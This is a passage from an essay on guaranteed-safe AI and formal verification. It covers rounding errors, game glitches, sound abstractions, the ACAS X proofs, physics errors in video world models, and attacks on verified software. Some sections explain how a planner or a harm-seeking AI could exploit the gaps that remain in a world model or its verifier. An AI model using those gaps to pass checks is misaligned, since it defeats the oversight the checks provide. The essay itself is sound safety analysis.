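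| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST-ByClass) | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST-Balanced) | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

For four of the five networks, allowing for rounding has little downside. The program takes a few milliseconds per image and rejects all the false certificates that Murray had found. With 64-bit numbers, allowing for rounding has no downside, but with 16-bit numbers the program certifies no images. This is a serious limitation because specialised AI chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, as Manino and colleagues point out. A proof assistant has checked Murray's theory, but not the Python program that carries out the test.

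Verifying a network's actual code is harder still. Manino and colleagues gave eight leading software verifiers 912 problems about neural network code, with networks of up to 170,000 adjustable numbers. On average, the verifiers answered 11 percent of the problems correctly and 3 percent incorrectly. A proof that accounts for every rounding error therefore still looks well out of reach for a world model made of a large neural network. Such a proof is much more realistic for a small set of equations written by hand.

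### When finite numbers help the verifier

Rounded numbers also help the verifier, because there are only finitely many of them. Manino and colleagues settled some of their problems by trying every 32-bit number, about 4.3 billion. One problem concerned the function *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which never decreases as *x* rises in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising *x* from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999. A complete search is certain to find such a fault, whereas a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would wrongly rule it out.

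The number of cases grows very quickly, though. A computer that tests 100 million numbers a second could try every 32-bit number in 43 seconds, but trying every pair would take almost 6,000 years. The console that ran *Super Mario Bros.* has 2 kilobytes of working memory, which can be in about 10⁴⁹³² states. Nobody can check them one by one, so a verifier has to rule out large groups of states at once. For the function above, it can compare each number with the next one up instead of checking every pair.

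Engineers can also choose number formats that make proofs easier. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network to widely spaced values. If correct results are always multiples of 0.01 and the computer's error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas verify networks that run on processors with only whole-number arithmetic. Their description matches the computer's calculation bit for bit. *TorchLean* (2026) gives a similarly exact description of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic in Lean, a program for checking proofs.

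For floating-point numbers, an exact description helps only if the computer performs the operations in the order the verifier assumed. A console game usually meets this condition because the same program always runs on the same kind of machine. But an AI developer may move a neural network to a different chip or switch to a faster multiplication method, and either change can alter the rounding. The developer would then have to keep the old configuration, repeat the proof, or use a bound loose enough to cover both configurations.

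## Approximating for speed and approximating for caution

Games round numbers and take other shortcuts that trade accuracy for speed, and the resulting errors can go in either direction. If every simplification in a safety model instead makes the world look more dangerous than it is, the plans a search finds where the model is wrong will be safer than the model predicts.

### What fits into one frame

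A scene with 1,000 moving objects contains 499,500 pairs that could collide. An engine has 16.7 milliseconds for each frame, so even if it did nothing else, it would have about 33 nanoseconds for each pair. If two objects have 5,000 triangles each, comparing every triangle of one with every triangle of the other takes 25 million checks, so no engine has time to do this for every pair.

Programmers therefore put simple invisible shapes under the detailed graphics. Two spheres touch if the distance between their centres is no more than the sum of their radii, which takes only a few operations to check. Engines also save time by not computing objects far from the player. *Minecraft* updates only the area near a player, so crops farther away stop growing and monsters stand still. Designers also tune the physics for how it looks and feels. In *Super Mario Bros.*, gravity is weaker while Mario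 is rising and the player holds the jump button, so the player can control how high he jumps.

A well-known glitch in the arcade game *Pac-Man* (1980) comes from a shortcut of this kind. The game divides its maze into square tiles and treats each character as being in the tile that contains its centre. A ghost catches Pac-Man when both are in the same tile, so the game only has to compare a few whole numbers. But if Pac-Man and a ghost move into each other's tiles in the same frame, they never share a tile, and Pac-Man passes through the ghost.

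This error helps the player, but other shortcuts can help or hurt. In *Minecraft*, a player may benefit when a distant monster stops moving but lose out when the wheat stops growing. Simple collision shapes can also miss real hits or register false ones. Suppose a programmer replaces a cubic crate, one metre wide, with a sphere. If the sphere just fits inside the crate, a bullet can fly through the crate's corners. If it just encloses the crate, it sticks out 37 cm beyond the middle of each side, so a bullet can hit empty air.

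Engines often start by checking whether the boxes enclosing two objects overlap, and look more closely only if they do. This saves time without missing any collisions. But the shapes used for the final check only have to be fast and fun to play with. In many games about dodging bullets, the hero's collision shape is much smaller than the hero on the screen, because players enjoy narrow escapes. A game's errors don't all have to be in the same direction.

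### Errors that run one way

For a robot that must not touch the crate, the enclosing sphere is an over-approximation. It includes every collision that could happen, along with some that could not, so any path that avoids the sphere also avoids the crate. The smaller sphere doesn't guarantee this, although it may be closer to the crate's true shape on average.

The safety specification determines which error is cautious. If the robot has to hold the crate securely, the enclosing sphere is dangerous, because the model would register a grip before the robot's fingers reached the crate. A modeller who needs to model both tasks can use the enclosing sphere for avoiding the crate and the other sphere for holding it.

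Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "sound abstraction" for a simplified model that leaves out nothing the real system can do. Their definition, in a footnote, starts with the real system's states *X* and a rule *f* for what happens next, which can include chance. The model has simpler states *A* and its own rule *g*. A relation *a* links each real state to the simpler states that describe it. The model is a sound abstraction if

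*f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*,

reading each side from left to right. On the left, the world takes a step and we describe the result in the model's terms. On the right, we describe the present state in the model's terms and the model takes the step. The sign ⪯ means that the right-hand side has to allow everything that can come out of the left-hand side.

Suppose a model records a car's speed only in bands one metre per second wide. If the real car slows from 20.4 to 19.7 metres per second, the model starts from the band 20 to 21 and must include the band 19 to 20 among its possible results. It must also include every band the car could reach from any other speed between 20 and 21, for everything the brakes might do.

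This condition lets a guarantee about the model apply to the real system without weakening from one step to the next. At the start, one of the model's possible states describes the real situation. If the condition holds, this stays true after every step. A simplified state must also count as forbidden if any of the real states it describes is forbidden. Then, if nothing the model allows leads to a forbidden state, the real system can't reach one either, however many steps the plan has.

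By contrast, the chance of an error grows with every step under the (1 − ε)ⁿ rule. That rule is right when the modeller isn't certain that the model is sound.

### Braking for an obstacle

A car braking from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *d* travels *v*²/(2*d*) before it stops. Suppose the car is moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a plan requires it to stop within 30 metres. One model fixes the deceleration at 7 m/s², a typical value for a dry road. It predicts that the car will stop in 28.6 metres, so the verifier approves the plan. Another model allows any deceleration from 6 to 8 m/s². In the worst case, at 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 metres, so the verifier rejects the plan.

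| Real deceleration | Distance the car needs | Result with the fixed model | Result with the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25.0 m | Approved; the car stops in time | Rejected unnecessarily |
| 7 m/s² | 28.6 m | Approved; the car stops in time | Rejected unnecessarily |
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | Approved; the car hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s | Rejected correctly |
| 2 m/s² (ice) | 100 m | Approved; the car hits the obstacle at 16.7 m/s | Rejected correctly, but only by luck |

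The last result is luck because neither model covers ice. If the gap were 40 metres, the verifier would approve the plan with either model, and on ice the car would hit the obstacle at 15.5 metres per second.

Now suppose a planner saves time by leaving smaller gaps. With the fixed model, it will choose a gap of just over 28.6 metres, which is too short whenever the brakes do slightly worse than usual. With the range, it will choose a gap of just over 33.3 metres. As long as the true deceleration stays between 6 and 8 m/s², no plan that passes can lead to a crash, whether the planner compares ten plans or a million. The planner may still overrate a plan's speed or comfort.

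The errors that a search can exploit are therefore the ones where the model isn't conservative, such as leaving out ice. A planner may well choose an icy road even though its model doesn't include ice. Ice makes the road dangerous but also keeps other drivers away, so the model predicts a quick and safe trip and gives the plan a higher score.

### Collision warnings for aircraft

People have built such a model for a real machine, ACAS X, which is designed to prevent collisions between aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace the system that large passenger aircraft carried at the time. If another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot one of 16 instructions, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or not to climb at all. It chooses the instruction using a large table of scores, which its designers calculated by optimizing against a probabilistic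 model of how aircraft move.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked this table against their own separate model. They defined a collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each instruction, they worked out the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it can't collide, and proved the result with a theorem prover. They then compared these safe regions with all 648.6 billion entries in the table.

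Their model is cautious about the pilot's reactions. In the main test, the pilot takes three seconds to respond and may accelerate up or down during that time at up to a third of the acceleration due to gravity. After that, the pilot may climb or descend faster than the instruction requires. But the model assumes that the pilot obeys, neither aircraft turns, the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the sensors are perfect. Real flights don't always meet these assumptions, so a proof based on them doesn't cover every encounter.

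For 97.7 percent of the entries, either the instruction was safe or no instruction would have been, so this figure doesn't measure safety. In the other 2.3 percent, about 15 billion entries, the instruction was unsafe but a different one would have passed the test.

In one of these cases, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same rate. If both carried on, they would pass about 1,000 feet apart. But the advice in the table is not to climb, so the pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two aircraft nearly collide. The developers traced the fault mainly to poor estimates of timing in the table and began to correct it.

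Most of the 15 billion cases were less serious. The proof assumed that the pilot would follow one instruction forever, whereas ACAS X can change its advice, and its designers deliberately let it wait before disturbing the pilot. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the model to allow a later correction, which reduced the number of suspect entries to between 32 and 899 million, depending on how the pilot behaves. The paper also reports that the ACAS X team had independently found one case like the do-not-climb example by simulation, so ordinary testing can catch such errors too.

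The proof covers the safe regions, but the comparison with the table is only a very thorough test. During a flight, ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring entries, which can produce an instruction that none of those entries would have given. Jeannin and colleagues checked the entries but not the blends.

The assumption about the other aircraft is the more serious gap. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions make the proof possible but "weaken the overall safety guarantees". One of their proposals was to let ACAS X choose the best-scoring instruction only from those inside the safe regions. This would remove many bad choices, but an instruction that barely cleared an aircraft flying straight could still pass, and a small change of course by the other pilot would use up the margin. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) describes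 a later proof that treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot makes independent decisions that may interfere with safety, for example out of confusion.

### What caution costs

A cautious model can easily reject so many plans that it becomes useless, as the car with speed bands shows. Suppose the model advances in steps of a tenth of a second, and braking slows the car by 0.6 to 0.8 metres per second in each step. A car that starts at 20.9 is still in the band from 20 to 21 after one step. The model records only the band, so the car might be at 20.9 again when the next step begins. The model therefore allows a car that brakes forever and never slows down, and the verifier will reject every gap, however long.

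The model is sound but omits too much detail. With half-second steps, braking slows the car by 3 to 4 metres per second in each step, so the car always leaves its speed band. Finer bands would also help, but the verifier would have more states to check.

The 2016 paper on ACAS X has figures for the same drawback. The researchers varied how sharply the pilot could accelerate up or down. For a pilot who takes five seconds to respond, the number of entries for which no instruction passed rose from 11.6 billion when the pilot could barely accelerate to 14.2 billion when the pilot could accelerate at half the strength of gravity. A careful driver can wait for a longer gap, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so when no instruction passes, the pilot still has to choose what to do without help from the proof.

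Adding ice to the braking model has a similar effect. If the deceleration could be as low as 2 m/s², a car with 30 metres to stop in could travel at no more than 11 m/s (39 km/h), compared with 19 m/s (68 km/h) on a dry road. Few people would accept the lower limit in summer. The builders can use the wider range of decelerations only when the road might be icy, but then the guarantee also depends on a sensor or forecast that recognises ice.

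Verification must also finish in a limited time. Dalrymple and colleagues expect "immense computational complexity" in producing and verifying models that soundly simplify the laws of physics. They also note that a more abstract model may be easier to verify but less accurate. Delgrange similarly notes that methods that construct a guaranteed policy by exploring every state of an explicit model require too much computation for open-ended settings.

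This pressure led Jeannin and colleagues to make simplifications of very different quality in their ACAS X analysis. They reduced each encounter from three dimensions to two and proved that this loses nothing under their assumptions about straight flight. They also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes during flight, for example when the ground is near, partly because including them would have made the comparison several orders of magnitude larger. This omission resembles a game programmer's shortcut to save computing time, and the resulting error could be on the safe or the unsafe side.

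People who build safety models have an advantage over game programmers because they can write down each simplification and ask for a proof that it is sound.

### Simulators trained to look right

Learned simulators don't usually come with even a list of simplifications. Developers train them to produce likely predictions, and nothing in ordinary training makes them err on the side of caution. Video generators are the best-studied examples, since some researchers hope to use them as world models for robots.

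Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, tested eight of these systems on 40 simple experiments. Each system received a picture and a written description and had to generate a video of what happened next. The researchers then tracked the objects and checked ratios that hold at any scale, such as a falling ball covering four times the distance in twice the time. The method scored 480 animations that obeyed the laws of physics at 97.5 out of 100 on average, while the best video system averaged 57.8.

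The falling-ball results show that a clip can look convincing and still get the physics wrong. Every clip passed an automatic check that the scene was consistent and the ball stayed visible, but the average score was only 26.6 out of 100. Passing that check adds 12 to 15 points, so the clips earned only about 14 to 17 percent of the points available for physics. The systems did much better on water settling to the same level in connected containers, where all eight scored above 93.

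Other tests have found similar results. *Principia* (2026) reports that none of the systems it tested scored above 0.42 on physics, despite scores of around 0.8 on standard tests of visual quality, and that larger networks were no more consistent. A survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), also finds that larger systems tend to produce better-looking and more coherent video but still break physical laws. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), experts found at least one physical glitch in 83.3 percent of third-person videos and 93.5 percent of first-person ones. These tests deliberately use scenes where physics matters, so the failure rates would probably be lower for ordinary footage.

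We need measurements in physical units to learn the direction of the errors. *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the downward acceleration of objects in generated videos. On real recordings, its method gave 9.78 m/s² for dropped objects and 9.85 for thrown ones, close to the true value of 9.81. The table gives average accelerations for some of the systems tested, using videos generated from simulated starting scenes.

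| System | Dropped objects (m/s²) | Thrown objects (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-1, 5 billion parameters | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| Cosmos-2, 2 billion | 4.3 | 13.2 |
| Cosmos-2, 14 billion | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Cosmos-2.5, 2 billion | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| Kling 3.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 1.2 | 3.1 |

The paths usually looked realistic, with straight drops and curved throws, but gravity was too strong in some videos and too weak in others. The smaller Cosmos-2 made both errors. In its average video, a cup dropped from one metre would take 0.68 seconds to land instead of 0.45, so a robot would seem to have about 50% more time to catch it. Kling and Runway had a harder task because they started from a single picture, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

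Results also varied widely between videos of the same object on the same path. If a planner generated several videos of each plan and trusted the most favourable one, it would often pick a video whose error in gravity happened to favour the plan. However, none of these benchmarks tested a planner, and many learned models built for planning predict a compressed state instead of full images. The results show that errors occur in both directions, but they don't measure how often a search would select them.

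A builder could try to make such a simulator cautious by adding a margin for its errors. The smaller Cosmos-2 gave dropped objects an average acceleration of 4.3 m/s², with a standard deviation of 5.1. A margin of two standard deviations would run from about −5.8 to 14.4 m/s². That range includes the true value, but it also includes upward acceleration, and hardly any plan for carrying a cup would pass.

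The builder can write in the correct value for gravity, but the friction of a particular floor is harder because nobody knows it in advance. Upadhyay and colleagues found that most of the systems could tell rubber from plastic, but tended to predict friction too close to the average for unusual materials, so that slippery plastic gripped too well. Predictions for these materials were also no more varied than for ordinary ones, so a builder who used the spread as a measure of uncertainty would get no warning. A car that planned its route with such a simulator might treat ice much like an ordinary road.

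## What formal verification removes and what it leaves

Game studios test their games but ship them without a formal specification or a proof. Glitches therefore show which errors survive testing, but not which would survive verification. People have searched hard for errors in some verified software, using random testing, careful reading and professional hacking. The results bear more directly on the claim that a proof relative to a model gives little assurance.

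### Three meanings of "verified"

A verifier needs an exact statement to prove. Game designers may all agree that Mario shouldn't pass through walls, but they don't write this down in a form that a program could check against the code. Many other programs also lack such a statement, including compilers, which translate source code into machine code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) points out that verification tools can't catch many compiler errors, because nobody wrote down precisely what the compiler was supposed to check.

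Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 by the strength of the guarantee. Improvised testing is level 1. Automated tools that adjust their tests to the system's responses are level 4, and a game studio that tests with learning agents reaches roughly that level. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much it has not yet covered. A level 9 verifier proves an upper limit on the chance of failure, and at level 10 people can also read and check the proof.

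Even a perfect proof can establish different things, and people use the word "verified" for all of these:

- A *plan proof* shows that a plan meets the safety specification according to the world model. The verifier in guaranteed-safe AI provides this.
- A *code proof* shows that the program that computes the model's predictions matches the model's mathematical definition.
- *Coverage* means that the model allows for everything in the real world that matters to the specification. Builders have to support this with measurements and experience, because no proof about the model alone can establish it.

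The table shows which of them would prevent some errors in a delivery robot's system.

| Error | Plan proof | Code proof | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner proposes a route that hits someone, and the model predicts the collision | Prevents it | No help | No help |
| A position is too large for its number format, so the program puts the robot in the wrong place, as with the extra floors in *Super Mario 64* | No help | Prevents it | No help |
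| The model's definition includes a rule that lets the robot through walls, as in the wall moonwalk | No help | No help | Prevents it |
| The model leaves out forklifts | No help | No help | Prevents it |
| The specification forbids collisions but not blocking a fire exit | No help | No help | No help |

Formally verifying the code would have prevented the *Super Mario World* run in which the console treats the positions of objects as instructions, because no sensible definition of the game would allow that. It would not have stopped Pac-Man from passing through a ghost, because the code correctly follows the rule about sharing a tile and the rule itself is at fault.

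Plan proofs would work unusually well in a game. Suppose a studio wrote a specification saying that Mario never gets past a locked door, and accepted only runs proven to obey it. Any run that used the backwards long jump to get through a locked door would be rejected, because the engine computes that Mario ends up on the other side. A world model, unlike the engine, can be wrong about what will happen, and if it wrongly predicts that a robot will stop at the door, the proof will include the same mistake.

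### Random tests of compilers

Yang and colleagues spent three years looking for errors in C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the others', that compiler had almost certainly mistranslated the program.

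The comparison works only if a program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose result is undefined, such as adding two numbers whose sum is too large for its format, and another 52 where the compiler may choose between several results. Much of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code is there to avoid both groups.

The search found more than 325 previously unknown errors in 11 compilers, including some that companies use for safety-critical devices. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The developers of GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, gave 25 of the errors their highest priority, which means the developers must fix them before the next release.

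The random programs ran hardly any code in GCC and its rival LLVM that the standard tests didn't already run. Many of the errors were therefore probably in code that testers had run many times, and appeared only when a program combined features of C in an unusual way. Speedrunners also find many glitches by combining a game's features in unusual ways.

One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of it translates programs correctly. Csmith found six errors that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in the unproved part that first reads a program. In one case, the translated program treated −1 as greater than 1.

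Csmith also revealed two errors in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. Some instructions have only 16 bits for a certain number, but the description omitted this limit, so CompCert sometimes produced a number that was too large. The proof was correct for the processor as described, which differed slightly from the real one. This did no harm because the next program in the chain rejected the oversized number.

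Csmith found mistakes in how every other compiler rearranged programs to run faster, but found none of this kind in CompCert. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the part that reads programs, partly in response to the first six errors. After that, the researchers spent about six years of processor time testing the version under development and found no wrong translations.

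Csmith would not have found every kind of error. Its programs did not use text strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, and it generated them at random, whereas a planner or an attacker can build on what has already worked. But the same search had found wrong translations in each of the commercial compilers within hours, so it was a fair test of the difference a proof makes.

Unverified compilers also improved as developers fixed the errors that tests revealed. Over the versions that Yang and colleagues examined, GCC and LLVM became at least a thousand times less likely to crash on a random program. But Csmith could still find wrong translations in both.

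In *Trust, But Verify*, Regehr reports that later tests of CompCert also went well. He took part in the original study and still wants an independent check on any verified program used for real work.

### Errors around the proof

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that it can keep running if one of them fails. The computers have to agree on the data even when messages arrive late, twice or never, which is notoriously hard to program correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three such systems whose developers had proved their code correct. They found 16 errors by reading the code, deliberately disrupting the network and file system, and checking for errors known from other systems.

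| Where the error was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 | A server crashes if a request arrives in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the program that looks for proofs crashes, another tool reports that the code has passed |
| Specifications | 2 | The specification does not require that a request take effect only once |

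Chapar's method for keeping data consistent was verified on the assumption that the network delivers every message reliably, but its servers used messages that could get lost or arrive twice. In an example from Fonseca and colleagues, one user replaces an old entry with a request, and a second user replies to it. A duplicate of the message that wrote the old entry then restores that entry, so a third user sees the reply but not the request.

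The missing requirement in the table comes from IronFleet, whose code ensured that each request took effect only once, although the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. A bank that relied on the modified server could subtract the same withdrawal twice. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and understood their guarantee differently, and they added a comment to explain it.

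The errors in the specifications and tools did not make the servers misbehave, because the code happened to be right, but they would have let a wrong program pass. Builders can make this kind of failure less likely by using a very simple program for the final check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof, however complicated the search that found it. In IronFleet's case, though, the fault was in another program, which misread the proof checker's output.

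The researchers also spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified systems' protocols, the rules the computers follow to reach agreement, and found none. For comparison, they examined a year's sample of 555 error reports for four widely used systems without proofs. Twelve of these errors were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. Two were in etcd, which uses Raft, the same protocol as Verdi. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total error counts, because the verified systems were small research prototypes and the others were mature products with many more features.

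The code in which such errors occur is short, typically a few hundred lines, so people can test it thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 errors. One of their tools checks a specification for gaps by disabling random parts of the program and seeing whether it still passes verification. The tool was run on three of IronFleet's functions. To produce a version that passed without protection against repeated requests, it needed an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third.

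Builders of guaranteed-safe AI could do the same with plans. They could remove a safety measure that they know a plan needs and check that the verifier then rejects the plan. If the verifier still accepts it, something is missing from the model or the specification.

Sometimes the proof covers only a design, which programmers then implement without a proof. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, a post by the software-testing company Antithesis, describes errors introduced at this stage. Antithesis still considers the formal specification well worth having, and estimates that versions of Raft written without one would contain many orders of magnitude more errors.

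In 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw in the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. Earlier proofs had correctly shown that this exchange keeps the key secret. But an attacker could resend the third message, and many devices would then reinstall the same key and reset a counter whose values must never repeat. The attacker could then read some of the traffic without learning the key. The proofs could not rule out this attack because they did not cover the installation of the key.

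### Hackers and a helicopter

Random tests and code reviews are used to find errors of any kind, while a hacker looks for one that gives control of the system. The hacker's search is closer to how a planner would select errors that raise its score. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes trials by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which hackers tried to take control of vehicles. They could not touch the vehicles, but they could read all the documents and source code, much as a planner might be able to read its world model.

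Professional hackers first spent six weeks testing ordinary versions of the vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines. They proved that it never reads or writes memory it should not, which rules out faults like the one that lets *Super Mario World* players jump to the credits. They also proved that the quadcopter ignores any message that is badly formed or does not come from an authorised sender. The hackers had another six weeks with full access to the new code and could not break in.

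The result does not show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, and the researchers also gave it a new processor, a new operating system and a way to recognise its operator. To isolate the effect of the proofs, someone would have to attack a version with all these changes but no proofs.

The programme later moved to a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself or carry two pilots. Its software ran on seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers have proved that it works as specified. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes how such a core keeps the parts of a system separate, so that an attacker who takes over one part can't reach the others.

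Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that the hackers wrote a virus that could enter the helicopter through a USB port meant for recording flight data. DARPA reports that the final attack took place in flight, with two test pilots on board. The attack failed, according to the seL4 website, and so did the hackers whom DARPA invited to steal the quadcopter at a 2021 convention. DARPA and the seL4 project both have an interest in reporting success, but they also took a real risk by inviting these attacks.

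The researchers did not have to verify everything on board, because separation kept faults in the camera software from spreading to the flight controls. A world model is harder to divide, because one error, such as in the grip of a robot's wheels, can affect many predictions. Builders can still separate the AI system from the machinery, for example by letting a small verified controller overrule the AI system.

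The trials also had a limited scope. DARPA's researchers assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded attacks on it. They proved that the quadcopter eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it, but jamming the radio signal could still keep messages from arriving. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have since broken into some formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. For example, repeatedly reading one part of a memory chip can change the data stored next to it, so a proof that assumes memory keeps its contents does not rule out such an attack.

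### What is left for a search to find

Ammann writes in ARIA's plan of May 2026 that as verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her programme therefore also funds tools that help people examine both, for instance by showing them unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

The benefit of this concentration depends on how good the search is. Suppose a system has 100 errors that an attacker or planner could use, and verification removes 95 of them. If a search has a 10 percent chance of finding any given error, its chance of finding at least one falls from almost 100 percent to about 41 percent. If it has a 50 percent chance per error, its chance of finding at least one is still about 97 percent after verification. Removing most errors therefore helps a lot against ordinary accidents and weak attackers, but much less against a strong optimizer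 that needs only one error.

The calculation assumes that the remaining errors are equally easy to find and equally useful, which they won't be. It also leaves out the advantage people gain from knowing where to look. Five errors in a few hundred lines are easier to find than 100 in 50,000, and people can repair the five if they find them first.

The Csmith tests and the work of Fonseca's team and DARPA's hackers all came before AI systems could write and analyse software well. An AI tool can read much more code than a human team and try more attacks, so it may find errors in assumptions that people had accepted for years. It seems less likely to find errors in the proofs themselves, since a simple program can check every step.

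### Symbols and the world

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI can accept everything that proofs have achieved in software and still object that proofs concern symbols, not the world. Engineers can prove that a Mars lander's program follows its design, but not that the lander will survive the landing. To prove that a new virus is harmless, a verifier would have to predict what it does in a human body over several years, which would take detailed data on the body's initial state and a far better simulation than any that exists. Even a valid proof about a machine may not apply to the physical machine, which could have a faulty part or a secret modification.

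The critics say that plan proofs and code proofs are possible but coverage is not. As a general objection to proofs about symbols, this would also count against the quadcopter proofs, yet the hackers could not break in. Those proofs were useful because the symbols matched the machine closely in the respects that mattered. The critics' examples are stronger than their general point, since nobody has a description of a human body that matches it as closely.

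Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies. One is that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. Let *p* be the chance of harm according to the model, and *q* the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters to the plan. Then

chance of harm ≤ *p* + *q*.

Suppose a better proof lowers *p* from one in a thousand to one in a million. If *q* is 1 percent, the limit on the chance of harm falls only from 1.1 to 1.0 percent. If *q* is one in 100,000, the limit falls from about one in 1,000 to about one in 90,000. The claim that proofs are weak means that *q* is large compared with *p*, which will be true of only some models.

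The reply is correct, but someone still has to estimate *q*. Chapar's developers could have included lost and repeated messages in their model, and the attempt at a proof would then have exposed the fault, but they assumed that the network was reliable. People tend to leave things out of a model because they haven't thought of them, and they underestimate *q* for the same reason. A planner's search can also raise *q* for the plan it selects, so an estimate based on ordinary plans may be much too low.

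Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably. Such a system would need to predict the world well, so it must be possible to build accurate models. This counts against the view that the world is too complex to predict. But an AI system trying to cause harm needs only one plan that works, and it can adjust that plan along the way, while a verifier has to rule out harm in every case the model allows. The AI system's knowledge might also be spread through a huge neural network, in a form that no verifier can use.

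Their broadest reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who would reject proofs in favour of testing alone, but it does not show that any particular guarantee is strong, because an explicit assumption can still be false.

Testing and formal proof also rely on different assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that travels a million miles without trouble. The test assumes that future roads will resemble the ones in the test, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Even if the roads stay the same, a car that fails once per million miles on average has about a 37 percent chance of completing the test without a failure. However, a road test can expose the car to things nobody thought to model, such as ice or forklifts.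 A proof covers rare combinations that the car would never meet in a million miles, as long as the model includes them. A system that passes both is safer than one that passes either alone, because their assumptions are unlikely to fail in the same circumstances.

### Choosing claims that proofs can support

Builders can avoid some of the critics' hardest cases by proving something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. But one early project they suggest is a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. The verifier would compare each order, as a string of letters, with a list of forbidden sequences, so it would not have to predict what any virus does to the body.

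This proof would rest on two claims about the world: that the machine makes only the sequence it has checked, and that the list includes the dangerous ones. Engineers can test the first by sampling the machine's output and protecting it from tampering. The second is much harder to test, because a new pathogen would not be on the list. The builders could allow only sequences that experts already consider harmless, but researchers would then have to wait for approval before making anything new.

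Formal verification leaves open whether the proof describes the actual machine. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems, since a regulator who did not produce the proof needs a reason to believe that it applies to the system. For software, one answer is to rebuild the program from the verified source code and compare the result with the file being checked. A physical machine needs inspections, seals or sensors that detect tampering, and all of these can fail.

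### From software to bridges and people

Evidence from software shows that proofs can eliminate almost all errors in the code they cover. The same should be true of any world model that people can write as explicit mathematics, since a proof about water levels follows the same logic as a proof about messages. The evidence on how much proofs cover is much harder to extend to world models. In the three distributed systems, the errors were in a thin layer between the verified code and its surroundings. In a model of traffic or disease, that layer makes up most of the model because nearly every equation is a claim about the surroundings.

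Bridge engineering gives some reason for optimism about physical systems. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade after engineers understood the theory better. Theory was probably not the only cause, since steel and inspections also improved. Engineers also relied more on wide safety margins than on formal proofs. Above all, nobody directs ordinary traffic to find a bridge's weakest point. A planner that chose which lorries to send across, in what order and at what speed, might find a dangerous combination that would not otherwise occur in a century.

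Builders can reduce this risk by simplifying the world, as with the gate that keeps forklifts out of a warehouse robot's shortcut. If a barrier lets only one lorry cross a bridge at a time, the proof needs a model of only one lorry, the bridge and the barrier, all of which engineers can measure directly.

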